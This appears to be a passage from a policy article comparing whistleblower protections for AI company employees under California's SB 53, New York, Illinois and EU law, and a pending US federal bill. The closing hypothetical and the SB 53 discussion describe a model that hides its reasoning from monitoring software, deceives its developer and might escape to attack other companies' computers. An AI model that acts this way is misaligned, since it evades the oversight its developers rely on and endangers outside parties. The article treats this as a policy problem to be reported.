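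This burden of proof matters because companies rarely admit to retaliation. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove the dismissal was retaliation. California's rule would make such a case easier to win, but her concerns probably would not have met the law's definition of a catastrophic risk.

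### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as an exception to the usual rule that state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. New York's protection comes mainly from its general labour law rather than the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI safety. The labour law covers employees, former employees and contractors who tell a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The danger need not meet a threshold of 50 casualties. Illinois, which also has a frontier safety law, added similar wording to its general whistleblower law in 2025.

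The European Union's whistleblower directive covers only breaches of EU law, but since August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. That act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee can report a company that fails to do this. The directive also covers contractors, former staff and job applicants.

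The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online tool in November 2025 that lets people report breaches of the AI Act anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Someone in San Francisco can use it too, but European law may give them little protection if an American employer then fires them. The Act also largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so a report about a model used only inside a company might not describe a breach.

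### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with five other senators, three of them Democrats. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI or a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system. It would also protect people who report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

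| | SB 53 | The federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | All current and former employees and independent contractors |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | No fixed number |
| Permitted recipients | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, and covered colleagues who can act | Regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, superiors, and colleagues who can act |
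| Main remedies | Court orders and legal fees, in addition to remedies under other state laws | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

Employees would need only a reasonable belief that they were reporting something the bill covers, not proof that the danger was real. Federal employees have worked under the same standard of danger for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required a threatened catastrophe before someone may speak.

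Under the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department did not decide within 180 days, the employee could go to federal court and ask for a jury. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration, so an exit agreement like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign at OpenAI could not stop a former employee from warning a regulator. Senator Chuck Grassley's office cites such agreements as a reason for the bill in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which reports that 22 groups wrote to the chairman of the responsible committee to support the bill.

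In June 2026, Grassley and Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential to pass. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill itself by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

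Democrats won both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the defence bill. If the protections do not pass before the new Congress meets in January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Another proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, could weaken the state protections. The draft, since split into several bills, contains its own whistleblower protections. But for three years, it would also override state laws on how companies build AI models. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that federal rules would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the office of Lori Trahan, a sponsor. If that included SB 53's employee protections, and the federal replacement was weaker or came later,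 some employees would lose rights they have now. Trahan has since been rewriting the safety part so that it overrides only weaker state laws.

Sayidali and colleagues support the federal bill but see three gaps in it and think Congress could close each one with tools from other whistleblower laws. The bill does not offer the kind of financial reward that Beri and Baker recommend. It also does not protect disclosures to independent experts, one of the channels that the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter requested.

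### Reporting inside the company

SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous way to report dangers internally. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share the reports with their officers and directors quarterly, withholding a report from any director accused in it. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticises the law overall but praises it for giving employees a secure channel and requiring companies to tell them their rights.

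Some companies already had such channels. OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns and runs an anonymous hotline. In 2024 Anthropic promised its staff a way to anonymously report breaches of its safety policy to the officer responsible for it. These channels are useful only if someone acts on the reports. The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack had already reached senior executives, without result. A formal report under SB 53 might also have brought their warning to the directors, if the danger met the law's threshold.

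The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) offers a more demanding model. An NRC employee who disagrees with the agency on a technical matter can file a differing professional opinion. A panel of people not involved in the original decision reviews the opinion and reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can then appeal the manager's decision.

In 2013 Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, filed one of these opinions. He argued that the plant should not run until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The panel disagreed, his appeal failed in 2014, and the plant stayed open. The process still gave him a technical answer that he could challenge. SB 53 guarantees progress reports but does not require independent reviewers or an appeal, so the managers responsible for a danger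 might also judge the complaint about it.

### A researcher who can name no broken law

Suppose a researcher in California tests unreleased models for a company covered by SB 53. She finds that one hides its reasoning from the software that monitors it. She believes the model could escape and attack other companies' computers, but her manager wants to keep using it for internal research. As far as she knows, the company has not broken any law.

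| What she does | SB 53 | Federal bill, if it passes | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells her manager | Protected if the risk is catastrophic | Protected | Protected only if she reports a breach of EU law |
| Tells a government authority | Protected if the risk is catastrophic and the authority is on the list | Protected | Protected only if she reports a breach of EU law |
| Shows the logs to an outside expert | Not protected | Not protected | Generally not protected |
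| Tells a newspaper | Not protected | Not protected | Protected only for a breach, and only if earlier reports failed or the danger is urgent |

Her job probably makes her a covered employee under SB 53, but the danger may be too small to qualify. If she thinks the model could shut down several hospitals, she can reasonably argue that more than 50 people might die or suffer serious injury, but she probably can't argue that if she expects it to steal passwords from one small company. The federal bill would cover the smaller danger if it was substantial and specific and she reasonably believed the company was failing to deal with it. She can't rely on that bill unless Congress passes it.

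She should also check whether the company has in fact broken a law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover how they manage catastrophic risks from using models internally. If her company promised in its framework to run a certain test before using a model widely and then skipped it, it has broken state law. She can report that without showing that 50 people are in danger. Colleagues outside the safety team can do the same under the older law. But companies write their own frameworks, and employees have little to report if the framework is vague.

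The model's behaviour may create another legal duty. Under SB 53, a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is a critical safety incident if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The company must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If she saw the deception during ordinary use and the company does not report it, she may have a violation to report after all.

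None of these laws would clearly protect her if she shared confidential details with an outside expert to check her reading of the logs, even if the expert understood the model better than any official. She could also be dismissed, as three OpenAI researchers were in October after a dispute over what they had told outsiders. She could instead describe the problem without confidential details, ask for permission to share them, or consult a lawyer about how to take the logs to the authorities.

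Outside evaluators working inside the company could partly solve this problem. If her company lets them see the model, she may be able to show them the logs without breaching confidentiality. They could also compare her results with their own tests. But neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators as recipients, so her protection would depend on the company's agreement with them. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo Research can interview. She might never get to speak to an evaluator unless legislators add evaluators to the list of protected recipients and the company has to let any employee contact them.
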